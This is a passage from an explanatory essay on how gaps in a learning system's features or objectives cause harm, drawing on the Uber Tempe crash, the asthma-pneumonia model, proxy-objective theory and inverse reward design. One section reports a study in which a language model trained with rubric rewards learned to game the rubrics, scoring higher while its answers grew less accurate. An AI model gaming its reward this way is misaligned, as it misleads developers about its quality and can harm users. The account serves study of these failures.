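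A more serious limitation is that a vocabulary is shaped by the tasks on which it grew. Every new term shortens some rules but makes the search for all others a little longer. With the three extra functions in the example above, a twelve-step solution that uses none of them is one of 23¹² possible sequences instead of 20¹², which is more than five times as many. A guide trained on past tasks can make this worse, because it steers the search towards functions that helped before.

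Past tasks also determine which terms a learner never adds. A library learner that started with "grue" and "bleen" and worked on emeralds until 2029 would have no reason to coin "green". The rule "emeralds are grue" would solve all its tasks, and a definition of "green", which would have to include a date, would only make the library longer. The learner could easily define "green", but the term would not become useful until the first emerald of 2030.

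A learner with an inadequate vocabulary still needs new information, whoever proposes the terms. If two boxes look identical but one is too heavy for a robot to lift, the robot has to try lifting them and record what happens. Its descriptions of the boxes then include a new measurement, which it can use to define "too heavy".

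## What harm follows when the vocabulary leaves something out?

A robot that fails to lift a box can record the result and try something else, but when a learner is driving on a public road, people may not find out that its vocabulary lacked a term until someone has died.

### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what the car's software did.

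The software detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of objects with that label. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was to continue along the lane. The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and treated them as stationary. It assigned pedestrians an explicit goal only if they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict from a pedestrian's speed that she would cross elsewhere, but only while it kept labelling her as a pedestrian.

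Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. The table shows how this affected the software's predictions for the woman in Tempe.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between the left lane and stationary |
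| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The sensors measured the woman's position throughout, and two positions a known time apart are enough to calculate a speed. But the software discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her label, so it repeatedly treated her as stationary while she was walking towards the car's lane. When a label lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would continue along the left lane, because it had labelled her a vehicle or bicycle and never a pedestrian.

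Each time the label changed, the vocabulary for predicting paths was inadequate, because a walking person and a parked object had the same description. The software had the label "other", which the cat-and-dog classifier lacked, but this did not help because the software assumed that unknown objects stay where they are.

The car lost the time it needed to stop while the software was making wrong predictions. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and increase its braking by up to 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, stopping from 45 miles per hour takes about 42 metres. The car still had more than 45 metres 2.5 seconds before impact, when the software predicted that the "bicycle" would stay in the left lane. That was enough to stop if we ignore processing delays. By the time the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it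 could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits.

The software then waited another second before responding, a delay Uber had added so that false alarms would not cause violent manoeuvres. It still did not brake hard, because it was designed to do so only when hard braking could prevent the collision. Instead, it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

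The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software, rather than any of this, as the probable cause. It found that her phone, which had been streaming a television show, was distracting her. She had looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak supervision of operators and lack of safeguards against the inattention that automation encourages. It also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

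Uber had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo, the manufacturer, simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming perfect sensors. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. If that system or the operator had intervened, the faulty predictions might have gone unnoticed.

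After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it could give pedestrians the goal of crossing anywhere and kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed. In Uber's own simulation, a later version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted her path correctly and braked in time. The simulation tested the later version as a whole, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

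More driving alone would probably not have fixed the problem. Uber's test cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times. Its operators had met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber used motorised dummies to train them for such encounters. The company knew about the hazard, but its software had no goal for crossing away from a crosswalk. More labelled pictures of people pushing bicycles might have helped, because the software could have used the woman's speed if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian.

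The investigation established how the software failed, but it cannot be used to estimate how often such failures happen, because it started from one death. Estimating that rate would require counting everyone who crossed in front of a test car, including those whose paths the software predicted correctly and those for whom an operator braked.

A later crash, in San Francisco in October 2023, involved a different gap. A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, but then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. The engineering firm Exponent, which examined the crash for Cruise, found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. Pulling over is often sensible after a scrape along the door. To respond differently here, the software needed a description that distinguished such a scrape from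 a collision that leaves a person under the car.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

The Tempe software discarded measurements it needed. A model can also fail because its data never contained the relevant fact.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe an American project from the mid-1990s. It trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate method, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

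Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia. The AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that when the researchers asked doctors about the rule, they said it probably reflected a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and that care worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana's *Transparent ML* (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek treatment sooner.

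The data described each patient by 46 features, such as age, asthma, heart rate, blood test results and findings from a chest X-ray. None recorded how intensive the treatment was or how long the patient had waited before seeking it. A model could therefore learn only how dangerous pneumonia was for asthmatics who received the usual care for asthmatics, while the researchers needed to know how dangerous it would be if a hospital sent them home.

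Suppose 20% of asthmatics would die with ordinary care and 5% with intensive care, while 10% of other patients die with ordinary care. If hospitals give intensive care to every asthmatic and nobody else, the recorded death rate will be 5% for asthmatics and 10% for the rest. A program that admits patients with the highest predicted risk would then send asthmatics home first, and their risk would rise to 20%. Testing the model on patients held back from training would not reveal this, because the asthmatics among them also received intensive care, so the low prediction is correct for them.

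More records of this kind would only make the 5% figure more precise. Adding the intensity of treatment to the inputs would not be enough either. If every asthmatic in the data received intensive care, there are no records of what happens to asthmatics without it, so rules that predict 5%, 20% or 50% for such a patient all fit the data. The same problem arose when *x*₂ was 0 in every training example. Examples of asthmatics who received ordinary care would distinguish between these rules, but Caruana notes that collecting them would be unethical.

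The project dropped its neural networks before any clinical trial and used logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of features, even though the networks had been much more accurate on one dataset. The researchers knew several ways to correct the asthma problem in a network, but they worried about similar patterns that the readable rules had not revealed. For instance, pregnant women might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

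Caruana and colleagues later applied a more flexible readable model to records of 14,199 patients from the project. It calculates the probability of death *p* from

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i\ne j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j),$$

where β₀ is a baseline, each $f_j$ depends on one feature, and each $f_{ij}$ depends on a pair. Each term can be drawn as a graph or a heat map. A term that adds 1 to the total multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. The graph for asthma went down instead of up, so the old problem was easy to see.

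The readable model was slightly more accurate on these data than the alternatives tested, as measured by how often a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. The readable model did so 85.8% of the time, compared with 84.6% for random forests (large collections of decision trees) and 84.3% for logistic regression.

The graphs also showed other suspicious patterns. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps because these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The graph for heart rate had an odd shape because 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0. Nobody had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so hospitals had apparently entered 0 whenever the rate was normal or nobody had measured it. The model therefore could not distinguish normal rates from missing ones.

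Removing the asthma term after training only partly fixes the problem. In the example with invented figures, an asthmatic would then get the same prediction as an otherwise similar patient without asthma, perhaps 10%, which is better than 5% but still half the asthmatic's true risk without intensive care. Retraining the model without the asthma feature can bring part of the problem back, because features such as wheezing may partly stand in for asthma. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature can change the graphs of correlated features. An expert can instead redraw the asthma graph so that asthma raises the predicted risk, but must use medical knowledge to decide by how much, because the data do not contain that information.

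Whether the term needs repair depends on the model's use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says that the original model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many asthmatics will die under the care they normally receive, and the model predicts this correctly.

Monitoring a model after hospitals start using it may not expose the problem. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts how long cancer patients will survive after radiotherapy. Patients with fast-growing tumours have short survival times, so doctors might use the model to spare them the treatment. But radiotherapy may help these patients most. If they go without it and die early, the prediction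 looks accurate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can harm patients in this way and, once deployed, still do well at separating high-risk from low-risk patients.

The pneumonia case is a near miss, since nobody used the networks to decide on treatment. Like the Tempe investigation, it shows how such errors can arise, but not how common they are in medical models. The other suspicious terms suggest that asthma was not the only such case in this dataset, but Caruana and colleagues wanted them investigated further before treating them as errors.

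### An objective that leaves out something people value

In both cases, the system made a wrong prediction, but a system whose predictions are all correct can still do harm if its objective has no term for something people want.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove when such an omission is certain to become harmful. In their model, a state of the world is a list of *L* numbers, one for each attribute a person values. Her utility *U* is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises. A state *s* is possible if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* is continuous and also rises with every attribute, so attributes compete for limited resources. Each attribute *i* cannot fall below a floor $b_i$. The person gives a robot a proxy, a continuous function that rises with each of *J* < *L* listed attributes and does not depend on the others. The robot then increases the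 proxy as far as the resource limit allows.

Their first theorem is that if the state settles, every unlisted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise a listed attribute.

The second theorem gives the condition under which this is guaranteed to be harmful. For every level of utility *u*, consider the set

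$$\{s : C(s)\le 0 \text{ and } U(s)\ge u\}$$

of possible states that are at least that good. These sets are all compact, meaning closed and bounded, if and only if the following holds. For any *u*, any proxy of the kind described and any unlisted attribute *k*, there is a number *B* such that if the floor $b_k$ is below *B*, optimising the proxy eventually brings utility down to *u* or lower. Since *u* can be as low as one likes, the loss has no limit if the floor is low enough.

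Suppose a program divides 100 litres of water a day between a garden, which gets *x* litres, and a household's drinking supply, which gets *y*. The household's utility is the sum of two attributes, log₂(*x*/50) and log₂(*y*/50), so doubling either supply adds one point and halving it subtracts one. The program's objective includes only the garden attribute.

| Litres for the garden | Litres for drinking | Program's objective | Household's utility |
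|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | −1.32 | −0.64 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.68 | −0.64 |
| 99 | 1 | 0.99 | −4.66 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 | −7.97 |

If the program starts by giving the garden 20 litres, its first changes help the household, and a trial that ended at 50 litres would make the objective look well chosen. Beyond 50 litres, each further gain for the garden is worth less than what the household loses. Between the last two rows, the objective improves by about 0.01 while the household loses more than three points.

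The floor on drinking water determines how bad the result can get. If the pipes always deliver at least 40 litres for drinking, the program ends with 60 litres for the garden, and utility is −0.06. The household is better off than at the start, despite the omission. With a floor of 10 litres, utility ends at −1.47, which is worse than at the start. With no floor, utility falls without limit.

The compactness condition excludes cases in which one attribute can be traded for another indefinitely without lowering utility. For example, if utility were *x* + *y*, every division of the 100 litres would be equally good, and ignoring the drinking water would do no harm. According to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, optimisation becomes harmful when each attribute adds less and less utility as it grows, or when increasing it means giving up more and more of the others.

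The theorem is convincing for situations that meet its conditions, but some real situations do not. Because *C* rises with every attribute, lowering an unlisted attribute always makes it possible to raise a listed one. This excludes attributes that depend on each other. For example, a farm manager told to maximise the harvest may have to keep the workers healthy, even if the objective doesn't mention health. The theorem also assumes that the robot keeps raising the proxy until it can go no higher. It does not establish how many real systems meet these conditions.

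Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply their model to a website that recommends content. They assume its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and content diversity are harder and more costly, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers list only revenue and engagement quality. In the simulation, total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same eventually happens with any other pair of listed attributes.

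Better optimisation makes the problem worse, but two other remedies might help. The robot could keep every unlisted attribute at its present level, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. Or the person could regularly update the list to include the attributes she currently cares about most, relative to the resources they use. In the water example, she would list the garden while it has only 20 litres and stop the program once it has 50. This second remedy works if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for her to react. Combining both remedies leads to the best possible state.

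Both remedies require someone who can identify the unlisted attributes. A household that knows it needs drinking water can protect the water even if the robot's objective never mentions it. The remedies offer much less protection for something nobody has thought of, because the robot would have to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

### Terrain that the designer did not foresee

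*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a method meant to protect people from omissions they have not noticed. In its example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target across grass and dirt. She assigns each terrain a reward, with dirt higher than grass, but does not consider that the robot might encounter lava. Her reward function therefore gives lava an arbitrary value, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive into the lava.

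Their method treats the written reward as evidence about what the engineer wants. It assumes that she chose a reward that works well in the world she had in mind. If *w̃* stands for the weights she wrote down, *w*\* for the weights she intended and *M̃* for the training world, the probability of her choice is

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto\exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb E\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\mid\xi\sim\pi(\xi\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\right]\right).$$

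Here ξ is a route, φ(ξ) is the sum of the features along it, and π gives the routes a robot would take in the training world if it used the written weights. The expectation is how much the engineer truly values those routes on average, and β measures how good she is at choosing rewards.

The training world contains no lava, so the written reward would have served the engineer equally well whether her true weight for lava was −10, 0 or +1. The written reward therefore doesn't reduce the robot's uncertainty about lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the robot plan for the worst plausible weights at each step, so it drove around the lava.

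In the first simulations, the robot had a feature for lava, but the engineer had not given it a sensible weight. In a harder version, the robot had no such feature and instead received 50 numbers for each patch of ground, with typical values that depended on the terrain. The engineer trained her reward on samples of grass, dirt and the target, but not lava. When the reward was calculated directly from the 50 numbers, the robot still mostly avoided lava.

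Both the literal robot and the cautious one entered lava more often when a classifier first sorted each patch into grass, dirt or target. The classifier had to give lava one of these three labels, and there was a fairly good chance that it would label at least one lava patch as the target. The raw numbers for lava still differed from anything in training, but the classifier removed much of that difference before the robot planned its route.

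This shows that a system can respond cautiously to an omission instead of guessing. But as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, the robot avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as unfamiliar dangers. The method also needs a set of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one. If the robot described terrain only by its red, green and blue colour values, a weighted sum of those values would probably not represent what the engineer wants. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), still assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features chosen beforehand.

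Examples of lava with a low reward would have fixed this failure, at least for a reward calculated from the raw numbers. But the engineer would have had to think of lava to collect them, and more examples of grass and dirt would not have helped.

### Grading rubrics with missing criteria

Developers of language models now often write their training objectives as rubrics. A rubric lists weighted criteria for a good answer to a particular question. During reinforcement learning, a second language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the combined weight of those criteria divided by the total weight. This lets developers train models on questions in medicine or science that have no single correct answer a program can check.

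A rubric is a fixed list of attributes, like the robot's proxy. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives one point each for mentioning a heart attack, advising the patient to call an ambulance and listing risk factors. An accurate answer that leaves out only the risk factors scores two out of three. An answer that includes all three but also recommends a dangerous dose of a drug gets full marks, because the rubric has no criterion for doses.

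Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a model learns to exploit such gaps during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 scientific questions with rubrics, then had strong language models compare the trained model's answers with the original's. Judges that used the rubrics preferred the trained model, but judges that assessed overall quality without a rubric preferred the original.

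The trained model had improved mainly on completeness and on criteria met by including a particular item. Its answers had become less accurate, less concise and less relevant. All the weights in these datasets were positive, so a false statement did not lower an answer's score unless it affected a criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics encouraged longer answers with more claims, though their evidence for this is only correlational.

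A rubric can also fail when a judge credits an answer for a criterion it does not meet. To measure this separately, Mahmoud and colleagues checked how often three stronger judges all rejected the credit that the trained model had newly earned on a criterion. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the share rejected in medicine rose from 39% to 65% over the course of training. With a better judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The better judge prevented most of the undeserved credit, but it could not penalise faults that the rubric did not mention.

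Two other studies describe faults that also differ from a missing criterion. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), the rubric contains the critical criterion, but because it adds up the weights, an answer that fails that criterion can make up the lost reward by meeting several easier ones. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that judges sometimes give a high score for empty assurances or generic safety advice when the required content is missing altogether. A developer can correct the first fault by changing how the rubric combines its criteria and the second by improving the judge, but a missing criterion requires a new term.

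Unlike an accident report, the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues gives percentages, at least for undeserved credit. The share of undeserved credit rose by a similar amount when they repeated the medical training with two larger models, but all these figures come from one model family and one collection of rubrics. The judges who worked without a rubric were also language models, and their preferences may not match those of patients or scientists. Even so, the two groups of judges reached opposite verdicts, so a developer who looked only at rubric scores could have mistaken a worse model for a better one.

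More questions with the same kind of rubric would not have corrected this, because the model would have got more practice earning the same points. *MetaRubric* instead uses the trained model's errors to revise the criteria and their weights during training, while keeping the requirements the original rubric was meant to express. These revisions can add a missing criterion only if something outside the current rubric identifies an answer as bad.

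## Can anyone tell before a failure that the vocabulary is inadequate?

Uber learned what its software lacked from a fatal crash, and the pneumonia researchers learned what theirs lacked because one of their models happened to produce readable rules. Developers would rather detect such gaps from the data or the learner itself. There are several warning signs, but each appears only under conditions that a developer often cannot check.

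### Contradictory examples

Two examples with the same description and different labels prove that the vocabulary is inadequate, provided that both labels are correct. A developer can check the labels by having a second person label the same cases without seeing the first set. If labellers make random mistakes in 5% of cases, the second person will repeat a given mistake only one time in twenty, so most conflicts that remain are real. This check doesn't help if both people rely on the same faulty record.

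The clashing examples also have to appear in the data. Twenty yes-or-no features allow about a million descriptions. A thousand cases spread evenly over them form 499,500 pairs, but the expected number of pairs with identical descriptions is less than 0.5. Real cases cluster, so repeats are more common, but two photographs almost never match in every pixel. An image classifier's training data can therefore omit something important without containing a formal contradiction.

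A version space can become empty without repeated descriptions, but only when an example eliminates the last wrong rule. A learner can request such an example instead of waiting for one. Gordon's *Queries for Bias Testing* describes PREDICTOR, a program that tests its assumptions about which features matter. It treats a feature as irrelevant if changing that feature in known cases doesn't seem to change their labels. To check this, it requests cases that differ from known ones in that feature, and a person or an experiment supplies the labels.

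In Gordon's example, small bricks are positive and all other objects are negative, but the learner starts with shape as its only feature. Its first examples are a small aluminium brick, which is positive, and a large steel object with curved sides, which is negative, so it predicts that all bricks are positive. A large bronze brick then turns out to be negative. The learner queries a small bronze brick, which is positive, so size must matter. It also queries large bricks made of aluminium, copper, brass and steel. All four are negative, like the bronze one, so it continues to ignore material. After these five queries it needs one more case, a small curved object, to settle the rule. A learner that responds to the same mistake by restoring every feature needs all 27 remaining objects as examples.

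PREDICTOR also tests its current rules after four correct predictions in a row, by requesting new cases that the rules cover and checking whether any have the opposite label. In Gordon's experiments, it learned about ten times as fast as the program it was based on when many features were irrelevant, but more slowly than that program when most features mattered.

The method assumes that the labels are correct and the recorded features are sufficient, so it can restore a feature that the learner has dropped but cannot find one that nobody recorded. Somebody must also be able to try out the requested cases. Gordon notes that it is practical to test whether small doses of vitamin C cure the common cold, but not whether a new chemical weapon kills people.

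### What a held-out test can miss

The usual check on a learned rule is to try it on labelled cases held back from training. If a fault affects a fraction *p* of cases, a random test of *n* cases misses it completely with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a fault that affects one case in 10,000 and a test of 1,000 cases, this is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{1000}\approx 0.905.$$

A random test of 1,000 chess positions could fail to reveal the gaps in Quinlan's 25 attributes. A larger test is less likely to miss them.

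| Cases in the test | Chance of missing the fault |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% |

A perfect score on 1,000 cases is still useful evidence, because a fault that affected at least 0.3% of cases would have had about a 95% chance of showing up. That may be good enough for a spam filter. But a fault that affects one case in 10,000 would cause about a hundred mistakes a day in a system that makes a million decisions a day.

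Wrong labels make rare faults harder to recognise, even in a large test. If 1% of the labels in a test of 30,000 cases are wrong and a fault causes about three disagreements, a developer will have to investigate those three along with about 300 caused by labelling mistakes.

Testing a suspicious subgroup separately is much more efficient than sampling from all cases. Suppose a fault affects one case in 10,000, and all the affected cases belong to a subgroup that makes up 1% of the total. The fault then affects one case in 100 within the subgroup, so a test of 1,000 cases from it will almost certainly find the fault. But to choose those cases, the tester needs a term for the subgroup, and that may be the term the vocabulary lacks.

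If a kind of case never occurs in the source of the training data, *p* is zero for that source, and a test drawn from it will miss the fault however large *n* is. The pneumonia records, for example, contained no asthmatics treated at home.

### Detecting unfamiliar cases

A novelty detector is designed to recognise cases unlike the training examples without knowing their correct labels. It gives each case a score, and the system flags the case for help when the score is too high. A simple score is the distance to the nearest training examples, usually measured between the values in a network's hidden layers. Another, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a case is from the centre of the training data, relative to how much the data vary in each direction. A deviation of five units therefore counts for more in a direction where the training examples typically vary by one unit than in one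 where they vary by ten.

Researchers often report a detector's AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar case gets a higher score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. To use the detector, a developer also has to choose a cut-off score. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar cases that pass as familiar when the cut-off is set to accept 95% of the familiar ones.

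A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) tested detectors on a network trained on 200 classes of photographs. On one set of unfamiliar pictures, the paper's own method had an AUROC of 0.996 and misclassified only 1.55% of the pictures as familiar. The next best method had an AUROC of 0.917 but misclassified more than a quarter of them.

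Novelty detectors that work well on photographs can fail on other kinds of data. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on networks that predict the properties of materials, holding out either clusters of similar materials or sparsely represented ones. Two standard detectors had average AUROCs within about 0.05 of chance, whereas detectors commonly exceed 0.85 on image benchmarks. In one split, for dielectric properties, the detectors missed the held-out cluster, but the network's error was slightly lower there than on familiar materials.

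Results also differ between kinds of image, so a developer cannot just pick the detector with the best record. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compared detectors in seventeen domains. The Mahalanobis distance had the best average but failed badly on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. NegLabel's worst result was better than any other method's worst, but it still failed badly on two other well-known image collections, including one of handwritten digits.

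Some of the benchmarks are faulty. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* found that a traditional set of pictures, supposedly far from ImageNet, included a re-encoded copy of an ImageNet picture. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) traced an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance, to a document benchmark whose "unfamiliar" class had been in the training data. The detector had correctly treated those documents as familiar. An audit of 24 standard benchmark pairs found no sign that this mistake is common.

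A system that acts also needs the warning to come in time. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in a simulated lunar lander. Corrupted observations were easy to detect. Changes in how the lander responded to its controls were harder to assess, because the detector that did best on them traded accuracy against delay.

A novelty detector works only from the description of a case, so a better detector would not solve the basic problem. If a robot's camera cannot show how heavy a box is, a box that is too heavy to lift looks as familiar as the others. The detector can flag an unusual combination of recorded features, but an unrecorded feature can make a case look unusual only if it also changes something the system records.

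### Disagreement among several networks

A developer can also train several networks, called an ensemble, on the same task and check whether they agree. The networks usually have the same design but start with different random weights and are trained on the examples in a different order. Because they all fit the training data, they tend to agree on cases similar to it, but they may give different answers elsewhere. An ensemble resembles a version space but contains only a few of the rules that fit the examples.

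*Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) used three networks to mark brain tumours on scans. Disagreement among the networks rose when the scans were artificially corrupted, but a single network's confidence gave no comparable warning. The rise was small, and the study did not test scans from other hospitals.

Agreement can also show how well networks will do on a whole set of unfamiliar, unlabelled data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that agreement ranked performance almost correctly on two unfamiliar datasets, with rank correlations of 0.926 and 0.979 (1 is a perfect ranking). This could help a developer decide whether a model is ready for a new setting, but a good ranking does not identify which individual cases will go wrong.

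The method fails when the networks make the same mistake. Networks that learn very similar solutions give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is wrong, as *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) explains in its study of networks that replace slow engineering simulations.

Language models from different developers can also share mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave fifteen models multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was correct for 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

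These figures are more encouraging if disagreement among the models is used only as a warning. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all fifteen were wrong on only 1.6%. A user who distrusted every answer that was not unanimous would catch nearly all the majority's mistakes. They would also get many false alarms, because a single weak model can be wrong when the others are right.

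An ensemble, like a novelty detector, cannot make up for an inadequate vocabulary. Its networks may disagree about two cases with the same description, but their outputs cannot show that the two cases need different answers.

### Poor fit of the best rule

A learner that writes explicit formulas can give a different warning. If even its best formula fits the training examples badly, its list of operators may be missing one. Rocha and colleagues got such a poor fit when they removed sine from the search program that had recovered sin(*x*² + *y*²), a function whose values form rings around the origin.

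The training points lay in a quarter of a ring, at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the origin. With sine available, the program's formula had a mean squared error of 8.8 × 10⁻³³ on these points. The best genuinely different formula had an error about thirty orders of magnitude larger.

Without sine, the best formula had a mean squared error of 0.022, or a typical miss of about 0.15, for a function whose values lie between −1 and 1. The program printed no warning, but anyone who looked at the error could see that the formula did not fit.

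The lead of the best formula over its rivals was misleading. The program scored each formula by

$$n\log(\text{mse})+k\log n,$$

where *n* is the number of examples, mse is the mean squared error and *k* is the number of parameters. Lower scores are better. Rocha and colleagues regarded a formula as a clear winner if it led by about 27 points. Without sine, the winner led by 64, even though the top candidates' errors differed by no more than 4%. With 1,200 examples, a 4% difference in error alone is worth 47 points. A large lead therefore shows that one candidate is better than the others, but all of them may be wrong.

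Rocha and colleagues also trained an ensemble of six neural networks. At distances of 2.2 to 4, its average error was more than 4, although the true values stay between −1 and 1. The disagreement among the networks was less than a quarter of their error, and so greatly understated it. In a separate test with the function 1/*r*², where *r* is the distance from the origin, disagreement was only 9% of the error. The networks all continued in straight lines in much the same direction.

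The recovered formula showed which distant answers the training data already contained. Sine repeats every 2π, or about 6.28. In training, *x*² + *y*² ranged from 1 to 4.84. A more distant point has the same answer as some training value if subtracting a multiple of 2π from its *x*² + *y*² gives a value in that range.

| Distance from origin | *x*² + *y*² | Repeats a training value? |
|---|---|---|
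| 2.20 to 2.70 | 4.84 to 7.28 | no |
| 2.70 to 3.34 | 7.28 to 11.12 | yes |
| 3.34 to 3.68 | 11.12 to 13.57 | no |
| 3.68 to 4.00 | 13.57 to 16 | yes |

The two bands marked "yes" contained 56.3% of the distant test points. The formula was right on these points to within rounding error, but a detector based on distance from the training data would have rejected them. They were on average farther from the training data than the other distant points, so the detector would have ranked them as less reliable. The networks also disagreed more about them.

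Rocha and colleagues conclude that only a system that commits to an exact rule has a reliable internal sign of whether that rule is right. Their experiment clearly shows that distance and uncertainty are different, but its conditions favour formulas. The function's alternating bands are unusually hard for distance detectors to handle. Formulas could also express the rule until the researchers removed an operator, and the exact formula's tiny error shows that the data were free of noise.

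Noise would weaken the warning. If measurements had random errors of about 0.15, even the correct formula would have a mean squared error of about 0.022, as much as the best formula without sine had on clean data. A user who did not know how large the measurement errors were could accept a wrong formula with that much error. Measuring the same points several times would help, because differences between repeated measurements show how much of the error is noise.

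A richer language also weakens the warning. A polynomial with enough terms, or a network with enough hidden units, can fit a short stretch of a sine curve very closely while being wrong at larger distances.

A perfect fit doesn't prove that a rule holds beyond the training data, either. The data covered only 0.61 of one period, so they contained no repetition. The periodicity came with the sine operator, which someone had put on the list, although Rocha and colleagues say that nobody supplied it. A law that followed the sine curve up to 4.84 and then levelled off would have produced the same training examples. The 56.3% of distant points are therefore settled only if one already accepts the sine rule.

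### Human behaviour that fits none of the robot's features

Poor fit can also be a warning when a robot learns what people want from watching them or from being pushed. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, studied a robot arm that carried a cup of coffee. It described each movement by three features: efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. A vector θ gives the weight of each feature in the person's preferences. The robot assumes that the probability of a demonstrated movement ξ is

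$$P(\xi\mid\theta,\beta)\propto e^{-\beta\,\theta^{\top}\Phi(\xi)},$$

where Φ(ξ) lists the movement's feature values and θᵀΦ(ξ) is its cost. The number β measures how closely the person's behaviour follows that cost. At zero the behaviour is random, and at high values the person almost always chooses the cheapest movement.

β sets how closely the person's actions are assumed to follow the reward defined by the feature weights θ. Other methods usually fix β in advance, so the robot has to explain every demonstration by choosing some θ. Bobu and colleagues made the robot estimate both, using 19 possible sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. If only a low β fits, whatever the weights, the robot's features don't explain what the person is doing. The robot can then stop and ask, or ignore the input.

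Twelve people guided the robot's arm from a shelf to a table. When the task was to keep the coffee away from the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations led the robot to the correct weights with high confidence. When the task was to keep the cup away from the person's own body, the robot had no feature for that distance. It gave all the weights about the same low probability and favoured the lowest values of β.

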